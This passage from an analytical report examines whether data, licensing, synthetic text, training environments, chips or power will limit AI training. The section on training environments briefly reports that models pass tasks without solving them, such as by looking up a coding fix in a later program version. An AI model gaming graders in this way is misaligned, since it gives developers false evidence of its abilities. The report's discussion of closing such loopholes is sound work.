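| Company records | Unknown | Months or more per company | Confidentiality |
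| Closed social platforms | 760 trillion | Weeks for the platform's owner | Privacy, low quality |
| Private messages | Over 1,000 trillion | Perhaps never | Privacy, encryption |
| Video and audio | Equivalent to 1,350 trillion | Weeks for the platform's owner | Little information per token |

Web text is quick to obtain because others have already collected and cleaned it. About 70 per cent of the 12.5 trillion tokens used in *Motif 3* (2026) came from Nvidia's open Nemotron collections. New additions are small by comparison. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a release of 173 billion tokens of fresh computer code, collected up to September 2025. This is equal to about half a per cent of DeepSeek's training set.

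A developer who wants to avoid copyright disputes can use *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. It contains 8 terabytes of text, or roughly 2 trillion tokens, which is 6 per cent of the size of DeepSeek's training set.

Books are the largest source of text that developers can add fairly quickly by spending money. In a sample that Villalobos and colleagues analysed, the average book had about 141,500 tokens, or 106,000 words. Google counted roughly 130 million distinct books in 2010, so together they might hold 18 trillion tokens. However, many exist only in libraries, and a developer has to find, buy and scan a copy of each.

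Company records are scattered among millions of firms and full of trade secrets and customers' details. Many firms let an AI model read their files while it works for them, but their contracts forbid training on those files.

Private messages are the largest source. In 2020, Meta's messaging apps carried 100 billion messages a day, or about 200 trillion words a year. But WhatsApp encrypts its messages so Meta cannot read them, and using private messages without consent would be a serious violation of privacy. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that even using everything on social platforms and messaging apps would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast.

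Much of the large supply of video is redundant. YouTube users upload more than 500 hours of video a minute. Even if all of it contained continuous speech at 130 words a minute, a year's uploads would contain fewer than 3 trillion tokens of speech. The much larger estimate in the table assumes that one second of images is as useful for training as dozens of tokens of text, which nobody has shown.

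### Licensing as a supply process

To license text, a developer has to find out who owns the rights, agree on a price, and receive and clean the files. With a single owner this can take weeks, but the talks can also fail. The New York Times began negotiating with OpenAI in April 2023 and sued it that December.

Finding the owners is harder for books. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) describes the search for owners in a $1.5 billion copyright settlement between Anthropic and a group of authors and publishers. The administrator gathered contact details from more than 170 publishers and many other sources, and wrote to 594,945 possible owners of about 482,000 books. Its expected expenses were about $15 million, or $31 a book. The two sides agreed on terms in August 2025, and by mid-April 2026 owners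 had claimed 91.3 per cent of the books. Licensing half a million books would take similar work, and each owner could refuse.

Few deals have public prices. The table uses figures from press reports and, for comparison, the Anthropic settlement.

| Deal | Price | Text covered | Price per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google, 2024 | $60 million a year | 600 billion tokens | $0.13 for the first year |
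| HarperCollins and a technology company, 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years | 141,500 tokens per book | $47 |
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | $250 million over five years | 10 billion tokens (assumed) | $33 |
| Anthropic settlement | About $3,000 a book | 141,500 tokens per book | $28 |

The prices differ by a factor of several hundred, partly because edited books are worth more per word than forum comments and partly because the deals cover different things. OpenAI, for example, can show News Corp's articles in its answers, so only part of the $250 million pays for training. HarperCollins asked each author for permission and split the fee equally with those who agreed.

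These deals add little text. If 100 publishers each licensed an archive of 10 billion tokens, the total would be 1 trillion, or 3 per cent of DeepSeek's training set. Some of those articles are already in public crawls, so the gain would be smaller. Most licences give developers legal safety, well-edited text and a steady supply of new articles. Licences are usually not exclusive, so a publisher can sell the same archive to several developers.

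### Blocked crawlers and pages written by AI

A website's owner can ask AI crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, examined the sites behind C4, a widely used training set. In 2024 it found that sites holding about 5 per cent of the text had blocked AI crawlers completely within one year. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was more than 28 per cent. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

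Blocking affects training less than these figures suggest, because a block does not remove pages from earlier crawls, and a crawler can ignore the request. It mostly cuts off new text, particularly news. It also lets site owners sell access to their text.

AI models are adding large amounts of their own text to the web. OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024. That is about 49 trillion tokens a year, half as much as all the distinct usable text on the indexed web, though most of it went into private conversations.

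Models trained on other models' text can gradually lose variety, a problem known as model collapse. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) warns that such models may also repeat errors and forget less common facts. DeepSeek's developers filter out mass-produced pages to reduce this risk. These filters are imperfect, so text from before about 2022 has become more valuable despite its age.

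### What the courts have decided

Fair use is copying that American copyright law allows without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original, among other things. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on whether fair use covers training language models.

Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic could train its models on books, and could buy and scan printed books for this purpose, but had no right to build a library of millions of pirated copies. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm to their sales. He added that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

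Anthropic then settled the claims over pirated books. It agreed to pay about $3,000 for each of 482,460 works, four times the legal minimum of $750. At trial, it could have owed up to $150,000 a work, or $72 billion in total. The owners gave up claims over past copying, but they can still sue over the models' output and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025, so the settlement doesn't work as a licence. It also sets no precedent, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out.

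The books contain about 68 billion tokens, or 0.2 per cent of the 33 trillion in DeepSeek's training set. At the same price per token, the whole set would cost about $700 billion. No developer could pay that for text, so if courts required permission for all training text, developers would train on far less.

On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit issued the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The startup ROSS Intelligence had trained its legal search engine on about 25,000 memos written by a contractor. Each memo contained a legal question and several passages from court decisions. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database.

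In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court found that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that the copying was not fair use, because ROSS used them for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. The trial court had found infringement of 2,243 headnotes. Thomson Reuters asks its editors to keep each one under 800 characters, so together they are probably no longer than three or four average books. Copying a small amount of text can thus create a large legal risk. ROSS could not have avoided this risk by buying a licence, because Thomson Reuters had refused to license its content to a competitor.

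The ruling's importance for language models is disputed. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues that the court's reasoning should concern AI companies being sued. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), criticises the ruling as bad for fair use and argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

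The court called the dispute an ordinary copyright case and noted that ROSS's system only returned existing passages, while a language model writes new text. Its decision also does not bind courts in California, where many of the lawsuits against AI developers are pending. The risk is probably greatest for specialised products, such as tools for lawyers, that compete with the publishers whose text they were trained on.

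### What a billion dollars buys

The table shows how much text a developer could get for $1 billion, assuming a used book costs $20 to buy and scan.

| Use of the money | Price | Tokens | Share of DeepSeek's training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying and scanning used books | $20 a book | 7 trillion | 21% |
| Settling claims over pirated books | $3,000 a book | 47 billion | 0.14% |
| Licensing books | $5,000 a book | 28 billion | 0.09% |
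| Paying people to write | 12 cents a word | 11 billion | 0.03% |

Scanning books provides more than 600 times as much text as paying people to write, for the same money. A developer who bought 50 million books would push up their price and struggle to find enough different titles, but even at $200 a book, scanning would provide more than 60 times as much. But scanning without a licence depends on Alsup's ruling. If higher courts reject it, developers will need licences for the same books, at prices that reflect the cost of losing a lawsuit.

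Only the last row involves writing new text. Publishers may open their archives and owners may drop their claims within months if they are paid more. But even if AI developers spent ten times as much on licences next year, people would write hardly any more than they do now.

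## Data made to order: repetition, synthetic text, expert work and training environments

A developer that cannot buy enough text written by people can train on the same text several times, have a model write more, or pay experts to create tasks for a model to practise on. Each option uses extra compute, so how far they can relieve a data shortage depends largely on how well compute can replace data.

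### How far a larger model makes up for less data

Researchers predict a language model's error with a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A ÷ N^a + B ÷ D^b

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error caused by the model's limited size, and the third is the error caused by limited data. Researchers estimate A, B, a and b from experiments.

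The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for knife blades and handles and infinite for interchangeable inputs. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) derives it for model size (N) and data (D). When a equals b, the benefit of a little more model size relative to that of a little more data is (A ÷ B) × (D ÷ N)^(1+a). Raising the ratio of data to model size by 1 per cent therefore raises the relative benefit of model size by (1 + a) per cent, and the elasticity is the inverse, 1 ÷ (1 + a). Estimates of a and b vary, but a value of 0.35 for both gives an elasticity of about 0.74.

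An elasticity below one means that the scarcer input eventually limits the result. If the model grows without limit while the amount of data stays fixed, the second term shrinks to zero, but the error cannot fall below E + B ÷ D^b.

Suppose that a model's limited size and limited training data each add 0.1 to its error. An equal split like this is the most efficient when a equals b. The table shows what it takes to reach the same error with less data when a and b are both 0.35. Training compute is proportional to model size multiplied by the number of training tokens.

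| Data available | Model size needed | Training compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 1 | 1 |
| A half | 2.5 times | 1.25 times |
| A quarter | 16 times | 4.1 times |
| A seventh | 42,000 times | 6,000 times |
| An eighth | No size is enough | No amount is enough |

Training a larger model can make up for losing half of the data. This takes only 25 per cent more training compute, but the larger model takes about 2.5 times as much compute to run. If seven eighths of the data is lost, no amount of compute can make up for it.

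The true penalty is probably higher for large models. The formula implies that a data shortage adds the same error to a model of any size, but Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens and found that the added error grew with model size. The formula also assumes that a model sees each token only once.

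### Training on the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), the best-known early work on repetition, Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over a dataset were nearly as good as new text. Further passes brought meaningful gains until about the sixteenth, after which returns fell extremely fast.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured this more directly. They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes and compared them with models of the same size trained on new text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after roughly this many passes:

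2.7 × (training tokens ÷ parameters)^0.24

That is between five and six passes for a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and about ten for one trained on 300. At that value, the nine repeats in ten passes count as 4.5 passes over new text, so ten passes are equivalent to having 5.5 times as much text. Epoch AI's forecast of when text would run out allowed for a gain of up to five times, so it already includes most of the gain available from repetition.

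Larger models memorise a small dataset sooner. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Further passes made the models worse.

Better training methods can delay memorisation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examined how good a model could get with only 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. With standard methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then increased weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and makes memorising harder. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions.

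In an extrapolation to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, this combination matched the standard method trained on 5.17 times as much data. The error still levelled off. Kim and colleagues expect the gain to persist with larger datasets, but theirs was less than a hundred-thousandth the size of DeepSeek's.

Diffusion language models learn by filling in randomly hidden words instead of predicting the next one. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported that, with plentiful compute, they gained far more from repeated data than ordinary models did. Xu and colleagues found that most of this advantage came from weak settings for the ordinary models. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had an error of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model had an error of 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42. *What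 Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the advantage mainly to the random hiding of words, which can also be used to train ordinary models. When Xu and colleagues did this, it helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much data.

Heavy repetition can also take too long. A model normally updates its parameters after processing each batch of text. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that small batches make many more passes useful. With small batches and other changes, a model with 1.5 billion parameters kept improving for 32 passes over a billion tokens, compared with 8 under the original method. But smaller batches require more updates, which lengthens training because the updates must run one after another.

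Min extrapolates the results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. The best training run would make about 214 passes over the text and take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s. It would need roughly 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only nine times as much as a recent leading model, so the main obstacle would be time rather than compute. Min projects that splitting the model across eight times as many chips would make training 3.75 times as fast, but it would still take six years. Min stresses that the extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, but a developer with a deadline still has to use larger batches and get less out of each token.

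### Text written by models

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes two ways to make synthetic text. A model can rewrite existing web pages, as better prose or as questions and answers, or it can write new material in the style of a textbook. Developers then filter the results. In *Recycling the Web* (2025), for example, researchers mixed the best tenth of the original pages with the best tenth of the rewritten ones. Training on this mixture instead of good originals alone raised average test scores by 1.0 percentage points for a model with 1 billion parameters and by 2.5 for one with 7 billion.

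Rewritten text on its own did worse than the best originals. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) also found that mixing rewritten text with originals worked better for every style of rewriting it tested, and that rewriting poor web pages gave competitive results if the mixture also contained good text. This could matter a great deal because developers' filters discard 60 to 90 per cent of the web's text.

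*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) tested how much real data synthetic text can replace. The researchers started with 164,000 web documents containing 200 million tokens. They had a model with 8 billion parameters rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia, then trained a smaller model on the originals and the rewrites. This was as useful as having 1.48 times as much real data, and the benefit levelled off at around 32 rewrites per document. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64. Inserting explanations of how each part of the original follows from the last raised it to 1.80.

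For each original token, a developer who used this method to make 32 rewritten versions would generate about 18 tokens of new text and gain the equivalent of half a token of real data. The average original had 1,243 tokens, and the average rewritten version had 708.

The gains may also be smaller for leading developers, who have no model better than their own to learn from. The model that did the rewriting had been trained on trillions of tokens, so some of its knowledge could have passed to the smaller model. The researchers argue that this does not explain the whole improvement, because the method helped even more when the model being trained was more capable.

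The model that rewrites the text can be small. *BeyondWeb* (2025) found little benefit from using one with more than 3 billion parameters. Its developers have a data-curation platform to promote, but they have also used it to prepare a 7-trillion-token training set for another company.

### When model output makes models worse

Suppose one document in a thousand in a training set mentions a rare disease, and a model trained on that set generates a thousand new documents with the same frequencies. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the disease. A second model trained only on the new documents would then learn nothing about it, and neither would later models trained on the second model's output. Over many generations, more and more rare facts disappear this way, and this loss is the main cause of model collapse.

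*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two further sources of error. A model may be unable to represent the true pattern in the data, and training may fail to find the best version of the model. The next generation of models inherits both kinds of error and adds its own.

Whether models collapse in practice depends mostly on what developers do with the original text. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves for a simple statistical model that collapse is inevitable if synthetic data completely replaces real data, but finds that keeping even 1 per cent real data changes this result. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can avoid collapse if synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data.

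*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites researchers who argue that accumulating data only delays model collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, but it also cites critics who consider many of these catastrophic scenarios unrealistic.

The experiments on rewriting support the critics, because mixtures with far more than 0.1 per cent synthetic text produced better models. The developers of those models filtered the text and kept the originals, whereas the mathematical results mostly assume that nobody selects what goes into the training set. The risk of collapse therefore calls for care, but it does not limit the use of synthetic text in the next few years.

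Selection works best when something other than the model can tell good text from bad. In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) argue that models can produce any amount of text, but developers are running out of independent confirmation that text is true. A computer can check a proof or a program, and an expert can sometimes check other work.

### Expert work and training environments

A training environment gives a model something to act on, such as a folder of code or a copy of a website. Each task has instructions and a grader, which may be a set of software tests or another model that follows an expert's marking scheme. The model attempts the task many times, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters to make successful approaches more likely.

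Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the training-environment industry for Epoch AI in early 2026. Specialised startups build many of the environments. Companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now supply environments too and can quickly assign large numbers of contractors to a project. AI developers have moved more of the work in-house to avoid suppliers' margins and keep their plans secret.

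| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000 |
| A very complex software task | $20,000 (rare) |
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Contract with one supplier | Hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars a quarter |

An exclusive contract costs four to five times as much as one that lets the supplier sell the same tasks to other developers. Like text, a task can train any number of models, and buyers pay this premium to keep it from their rivals.

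If experts and the people who check their work cost $100 an hour on average, a task at these prices takes 2 to 20 hours. At 10 hours each, a million tasks would take about 5,000 people one year to complete, far fewer than the ten million people in Epoch AI's calculation about writing new text. Suppliers sell by the quarter, so a developer can probably get more ordinary tasks within months.

Companies publish little about the size of the market for training environments. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. If four developers each spent that much, the market would be worth about $4 billion in 2026. For comparison, OpenAI alone was projected to spend around $19 billion on compute for research and development that year.

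Suppliers told Barber and Denain that their biggest problem was maintaining quality as they expanded. Experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage, and some have a language model do the work they are paid for. Models also find ways to pass tasks without solving them. In one type of coding task, a model can look up the fix in a later version of the program. Closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing.

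Tasks must also be the right difficulty, because a model learns nothing from a task that it always passes or always fails. Buyers want a success rate of at least 2 to 3 per cent at the start. At 2 per cent, there is a 73 per cent chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds. Once a model succeeds about 70 per cent of the time, developers may discard the task. Tasks therefore stop being useful as models improve, in a way that text does not, and suppliers have to keep making harder ones.

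AI models can write some of the tasks themselves. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a researcher's blog, people typically write a few dozen to a few hundred tasks for a test of AI agents. That is far too few for training, so developers are trying to generate environments automatically. A model can easily plant a fault in a program and use the existing tests to check the repair. Copying a whole product is harder, and one researcher complained to Barber and Denain that everyone has AI write buggy copies of websites, which are useless for training.

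Compute is a large part of the cost of a reinforcement learning (RL) task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* puts the cost of one attempt at $1.50, based on about 100,000 tokens at the $15 per million that xAI charged for its Grok 4 model. Mechanize expected attempts to become five times as long within a year. It estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute per task, which would pay for 320 attempts of 500,000 tokens.

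Mechanize, which sells environments, concludes that developers should buy expensive ones. Its figure for the cost of the attempts depends on what else the developer could use the chips for. If gross margins on inference exceed 90 per cent, as SemiAnalysis estimates, the attempts cost the developer less than $240. But a developer who is short of chips gives up sales to make the attempts, so Mechanize's higher figure is more realistic during a shortage.

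### What agents and robots collect

Developers could learn from the result each time someone uses their AI agents. Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, can build training tasks from its users' data. Users also give Cursor free feedback on the code it suggests when they keep or delete it.

A million agent sessions a day, at 100,000 tokens each, would produce about 36 trillion tokens a year, more than DeepSeek's whole training set. But most of those tokens would be the model's own words or files it had read. The responses from the software and the user contain the new information, and they may total a few hundred tokens per session. Some websites also keep agents out. Amazon has blocked most of them and sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent.

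Feedback can be slow. A programmer finds out within minutes whether a bug fix works, but a company may need a year to find out whether a business plan does. Developers can't shorten that year by running more agents, though they can learn from many plans at once.

Robots collect data only as fast as they move. A company with 10,000 robots working 16 hours a day would record about 58 million hours a year, less than a quarter of what people upload to YouTube. Robot recordings are more useful than YouTube videos for learning to handle objects because they include the robot's movements and often the forces on its hands. But doubling the amount would take another 10,000 robots, with people to maintain them and places for them to work. Simulated robots can practise much faster, but their skills carry over to real robots only if the simulation is accurate enough.

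### Where supply responds quickly and where it does not

In *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), researchers led by Google DeepMind suggest that developers may overcome a shortage of good data relatively smoothly by training models on their own interactions with simulations and the real world. This is convincing for work that a computer can check, but much less so for other work. The times and judgements in the table are rough.

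| Type of work | How to check a result | Time per check | Response of supply to money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Known answer or proof checker | Seconds to minutes | Very fast |
| Programming | Software tests | Minutes | Fast |
| Office tasks | Reference answer or marking scheme | Minutes, once the environment exists | Months |
| Projects lasting months | Experts review the whole result | Days to weeks | Slow |
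| Laboratory and factory work | Physical experiment | Hours to months | Slow |
| Strategy, taste, rare expertise | A few experts, who may disagree | Hours to years | Very slow |

Mathematics is the clearest case of elastic supply, because a developer who wants twice as much mathematical data mainly needs twice as much compute. A model can invent a problem and attempt a proof, and a program such as Lean can check every step without human help. Genewein and colleagues point to the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's models produced in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean.

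The data that is easiest to produce is not always the most useful. An environment builder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't improve other abilities as much, and another interviewee thought demand for them might be shrinking. Some programming data is slow to produce, because a program can pass its tests and still be badly designed, and judging the design takes an experienced programmer.

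Long projects are harder because they take more expert time to write and grade, and because it is hard to tell which of many decisions led to success or failure. Unreliable websites and other outside systems add to the problem. In an example from Ding and Wang, an agent buys goods for a company in six steps. If the outside systems respond correctly 90 per cent of the time at each step, the whole purchase succeeds only 53 per cent of the time, even if the agent makes no mistakes. They want developers to train agents on reliable commercial marketplaces, where a payment or delivery proves that a step worked. Ding and Wang both work for Alibaba, which runs such marketplaces, but the calculation holds for any long task.

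Physical experiments are the slowest to expand because each attempt uses materials and equipment. If a laboratory test costs $500, 320 attempts at one task cost $160,000, compared with $2,400 for the programming task. A developer can pay for more laboratories to run tests in parallel, but that doesn't shorten the two weeks a cell culture may take to grow. Ding and Wang argue that the speed of physical tests will limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

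### A data shortage becomes a demand for compute

Hao and Merrill calculate what a profit-seeking developer would do with a fixed amount of data and no substitute for it. The best model size would depend on the amount of data, not the price of computing. If chips became 40 per cent more efficient, the developer would train the same model and spend 29 per cent less. Such a shortage of data would therefore reduce demand for accelerators.

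Synthetic text can increase the need for compute. Rewriting every document in DeepSeek's training set 32 times would produce about 600 trillion tokens. A rewriting model with 3 billion parameters would need about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to do this, or 4 per cent of the compute used in a recent leading training run. But a single training pass over the new text would take 18 times as much compute as a pass over the originals. Even the best result, a gain of 1.8 times, would make up for only about 13 months of growth in real text at the rate DeepSeek's training set has been growing.

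Practice in training environments uses even more. By Mechanize's figures, a model makes 320 attempts at each task and writes 500,000 tokens per attempt, or 160 million tokens per task. Over a million tasks, models would write 160 trillion tokens, more than all the distinct, usable text on the indexed web. Paying people $1,000 to create each task would cost the developer $1 billion, and the compute to use the tasks would cost another $2.4 billion.

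A developer with plenty of chips can therefore get around much of a data shortage, at least in mathematics and programming. A developer with too few has to choose between making data, training on it and serving customers, so a shortage of data may show up as a shortage of compute.

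## Which input binds first: forecasts and evidence

A shortage of one input can look like a shortage of another, so forecasters need a common unit to compare them. In 2024 Epoch AI compared inputs by the largest training run each would allow by 2030. For power, chips and data, it estimated how much would exist by then, how much one developer could use, and how many calculations that share would allow in a run of two to nine months.

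Epoch AI's power estimate, for example, started from about 40 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States. Growth of 15 per cent a year would bring this to 90 gigawatts in 2030, with 30 used for AI and 60 for other purposes. The largest developer might have a third of the AI capacity and put 80 per cent of its share, or 8 gigawatts, into one training run.

The study also considered communication delay. Developers train a model on one batch of text after another, and within each batch the chips have to exchange results at every layer before starting the next layer. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so above some size a run can't finish in nine months however many chips it has.

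| Limit | Estimate for 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 400–20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | At least 0.3–0.4 milliseconds per layer and batch | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

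Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, using about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. It expected power to be the tightest limit, followed by chips, but the ranges of its estimates overlap so much that the order could easily be different. Epoch AI also thought power might be easier to expand than chip production, because the energy industry has many more suppliers than the chip industry.

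A year later, *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), forecast how much power the largest training run would need. It assumes that each year training compute grows 4.2-fold, energy efficiency improves by 33 to 52 per cent and runs get 10 to 20 per cent longer. Together, these assumptions imply that the power needed grows roughly 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year. The largest runs drew 100 to 150 megawatts in 2025, so they would need 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. This is a forecast of demand, and Epoch AI cautions that it may not be possible to supply that much power, especially at the upper end.

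### How the forecasts look at the end of 2026

The 2024 estimate of power for AI was far too low. Epoch AI calculates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. The earlier figure of just over 10 gigawatts leaves out servers, networks and cooling. According to Epoch AI, customs records suggest that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. That would put the American share at about 22 gigawatts. At recent growth rates, the American share would pass 30 gigawatts during 2026, four years earlier than the 2024 estimate implied, if the owners could switch on all the chips.

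Chip production is also ahead of what the study's forecast required. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about that many in total by the end of 2025, and the world's stock has been growing 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a fifth of the stock would have 20 million in the second half of 2027.

Training runs have grown less than this, as far as outsiders can tell. The largest listed by Epoch AI is xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Colossus 2, with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, could do 20 times as much in four months of 8-bit training at 35 per cent of its rated speed. Developers seem to use their chips for other work too, such as experiments and serving customers. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will still reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in early 2029.

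EPRI's range for 2030 looks reasonable. The site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, already has about 1.1 gigawatts, and Epoch AI finds that the largest site's power doubles every ten months. At that pace, the largest site would reach 16 gigawatts in early 2030. At the slower pace that Epoch AI projects for the next year, it would reach about 7 gigawatts at the end of 2030. However, a training run may use only part of a site or several sites at once.

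### Chips waiting for power

In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company lacked power more than it lacked chips. As the newsletter ruima explains, chips sit idle without a powered building to house them. Microsoft is one of the world's largest buyers of chips and power, so if it could not find enough powered buildings, smaller companies were unlikely to do better.

Epoch AI projected in April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI thought developers could probably get the chips and the money, but perhaps not the power.

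Politics is another reason to expect power to run short first. AI developers can outbid phone makers for memory chips, but they can't outbid households for electricity in the same way, because regulators set many electricity prices and voters object when their bills rise.

A rough calculation supports the concern. If AI's power needs grow 1.8-fold a year, the chips sold in 2026 will add about 24 gigawatts to the 30 needed at the end of 2025. If 72 per cent of those chips go to the United States, American sites will need another 17 gigawatts. SynMax expected developers to open only about 10 gigawatts of American data centres in 2026, which leaves a gap of about 7 gigawatts, large enough to take seriously. The comparison is loose, though, because some chips go into existing buildings, others are still in transit, and SemiAnalysis expected more construction than SynMax did.

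Epoch AI made the case against this view in December 2025. American power supply had stagnated for decades, it argued, mainly because demand had, and electricity prices had barely changed after inflation. Even if AI needed 100 gigawatts in the United States by 2030, developers had several ways to get it:

- GE Vernova and Siemens Energy planned to build more than 200 gigawatts of gas turbines by 2030.
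- Solar installations at the 2024 rate would add 200 gigawatts in five years, worth about 40 gigawatts of steady supply.
- Data centres that cut their use at peak times could draw on 76 to 126 gigawatts of spare grid capacity.

Power costs about a tenth as much as chips, so developers could afford to pay extra for it. Epoch AI therefore expected power shortages to delay projects by months rather than years.

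The turbine figure covers the whole world, so only part of that supply will reach the United States. The country provides about 40 per cent of GE Vernova's revenue and 20 per cent of Siemens Energy's. If turbines are distributed in proportion to revenue, American customers would get about 70 gigawatts, enough to meet a little under 60 gigawatts of peak demand, and AI would have to share that with everyone else. The remaining production slots before 2030 have also sold out since Epoch AI wrote. The total would still exceed 100 gigawatts, but only if AI gets most of the new supply and grid operators accept flexible customers on a scale that nobody has tried.

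Epoch AI is more convincing about the length of the delays. Developers who could not get turbines ordered gas engines, which arrive in 15 to 24 months. When power was short, companies that could pay for their own power plants have mostly paid more and opened their data centers later, while companies that depend on the grid have fewer options.

### Powered buildings waiting for chips

By the autumn of 2026 the most visible shortages were in chips. TSMC could not meet demand for advanced wafers and packaging, Samsung's average memory price was 3.7 times its 2025 level, and SK Hynix's customers wanted more than twice what it could supply. TSMC teams that visited American data centres reported that the cloud companies had prepared well for their power needs.

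The high price of memory is the best evidence that chips are scarcer than power. A company whose accelerators are sitting in a warehouse for lack of power has little reason to buy more memory at nearly four times last year's price. If most large buyers were in that position, they would postpone their orders and the price would fall. Some may be buying now for data centres that open in 2028, but Samsung's high prices are for chips it has already delivered.

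These shortages also fit the 2024 study, which identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the main obstacles to making more accelerators. It projected that production would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year, and the number of chips in leading supercomputers has grown by about 60 per cent.

### Idle chips, empty buildings, prices and queues

Idle chips don't prove that power is short, because a growing industry always has some chips waiting to be installed. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were working if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. Installation time alone can therefore leave 4 million out of use. A growing gap between delivery and operation would be a better sign of a power shortage. At CoreWeave that gap shrank during 2025, though this is only one company.

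Empty buildings with working power would instead show that chips are short. Companies have little reason to publicise either kind of waste, and what executives say about it calls for some caution. A speaker on a podcast from the energy news site Latitude Media considered power a real bottleneck but warned that it could become a comfortable scapegoat. A cloud company that blames the grid doesn't have to explain slow construction or weak sales, but cloud companies asking TSMC for more chips have a reason to play down their power problems.

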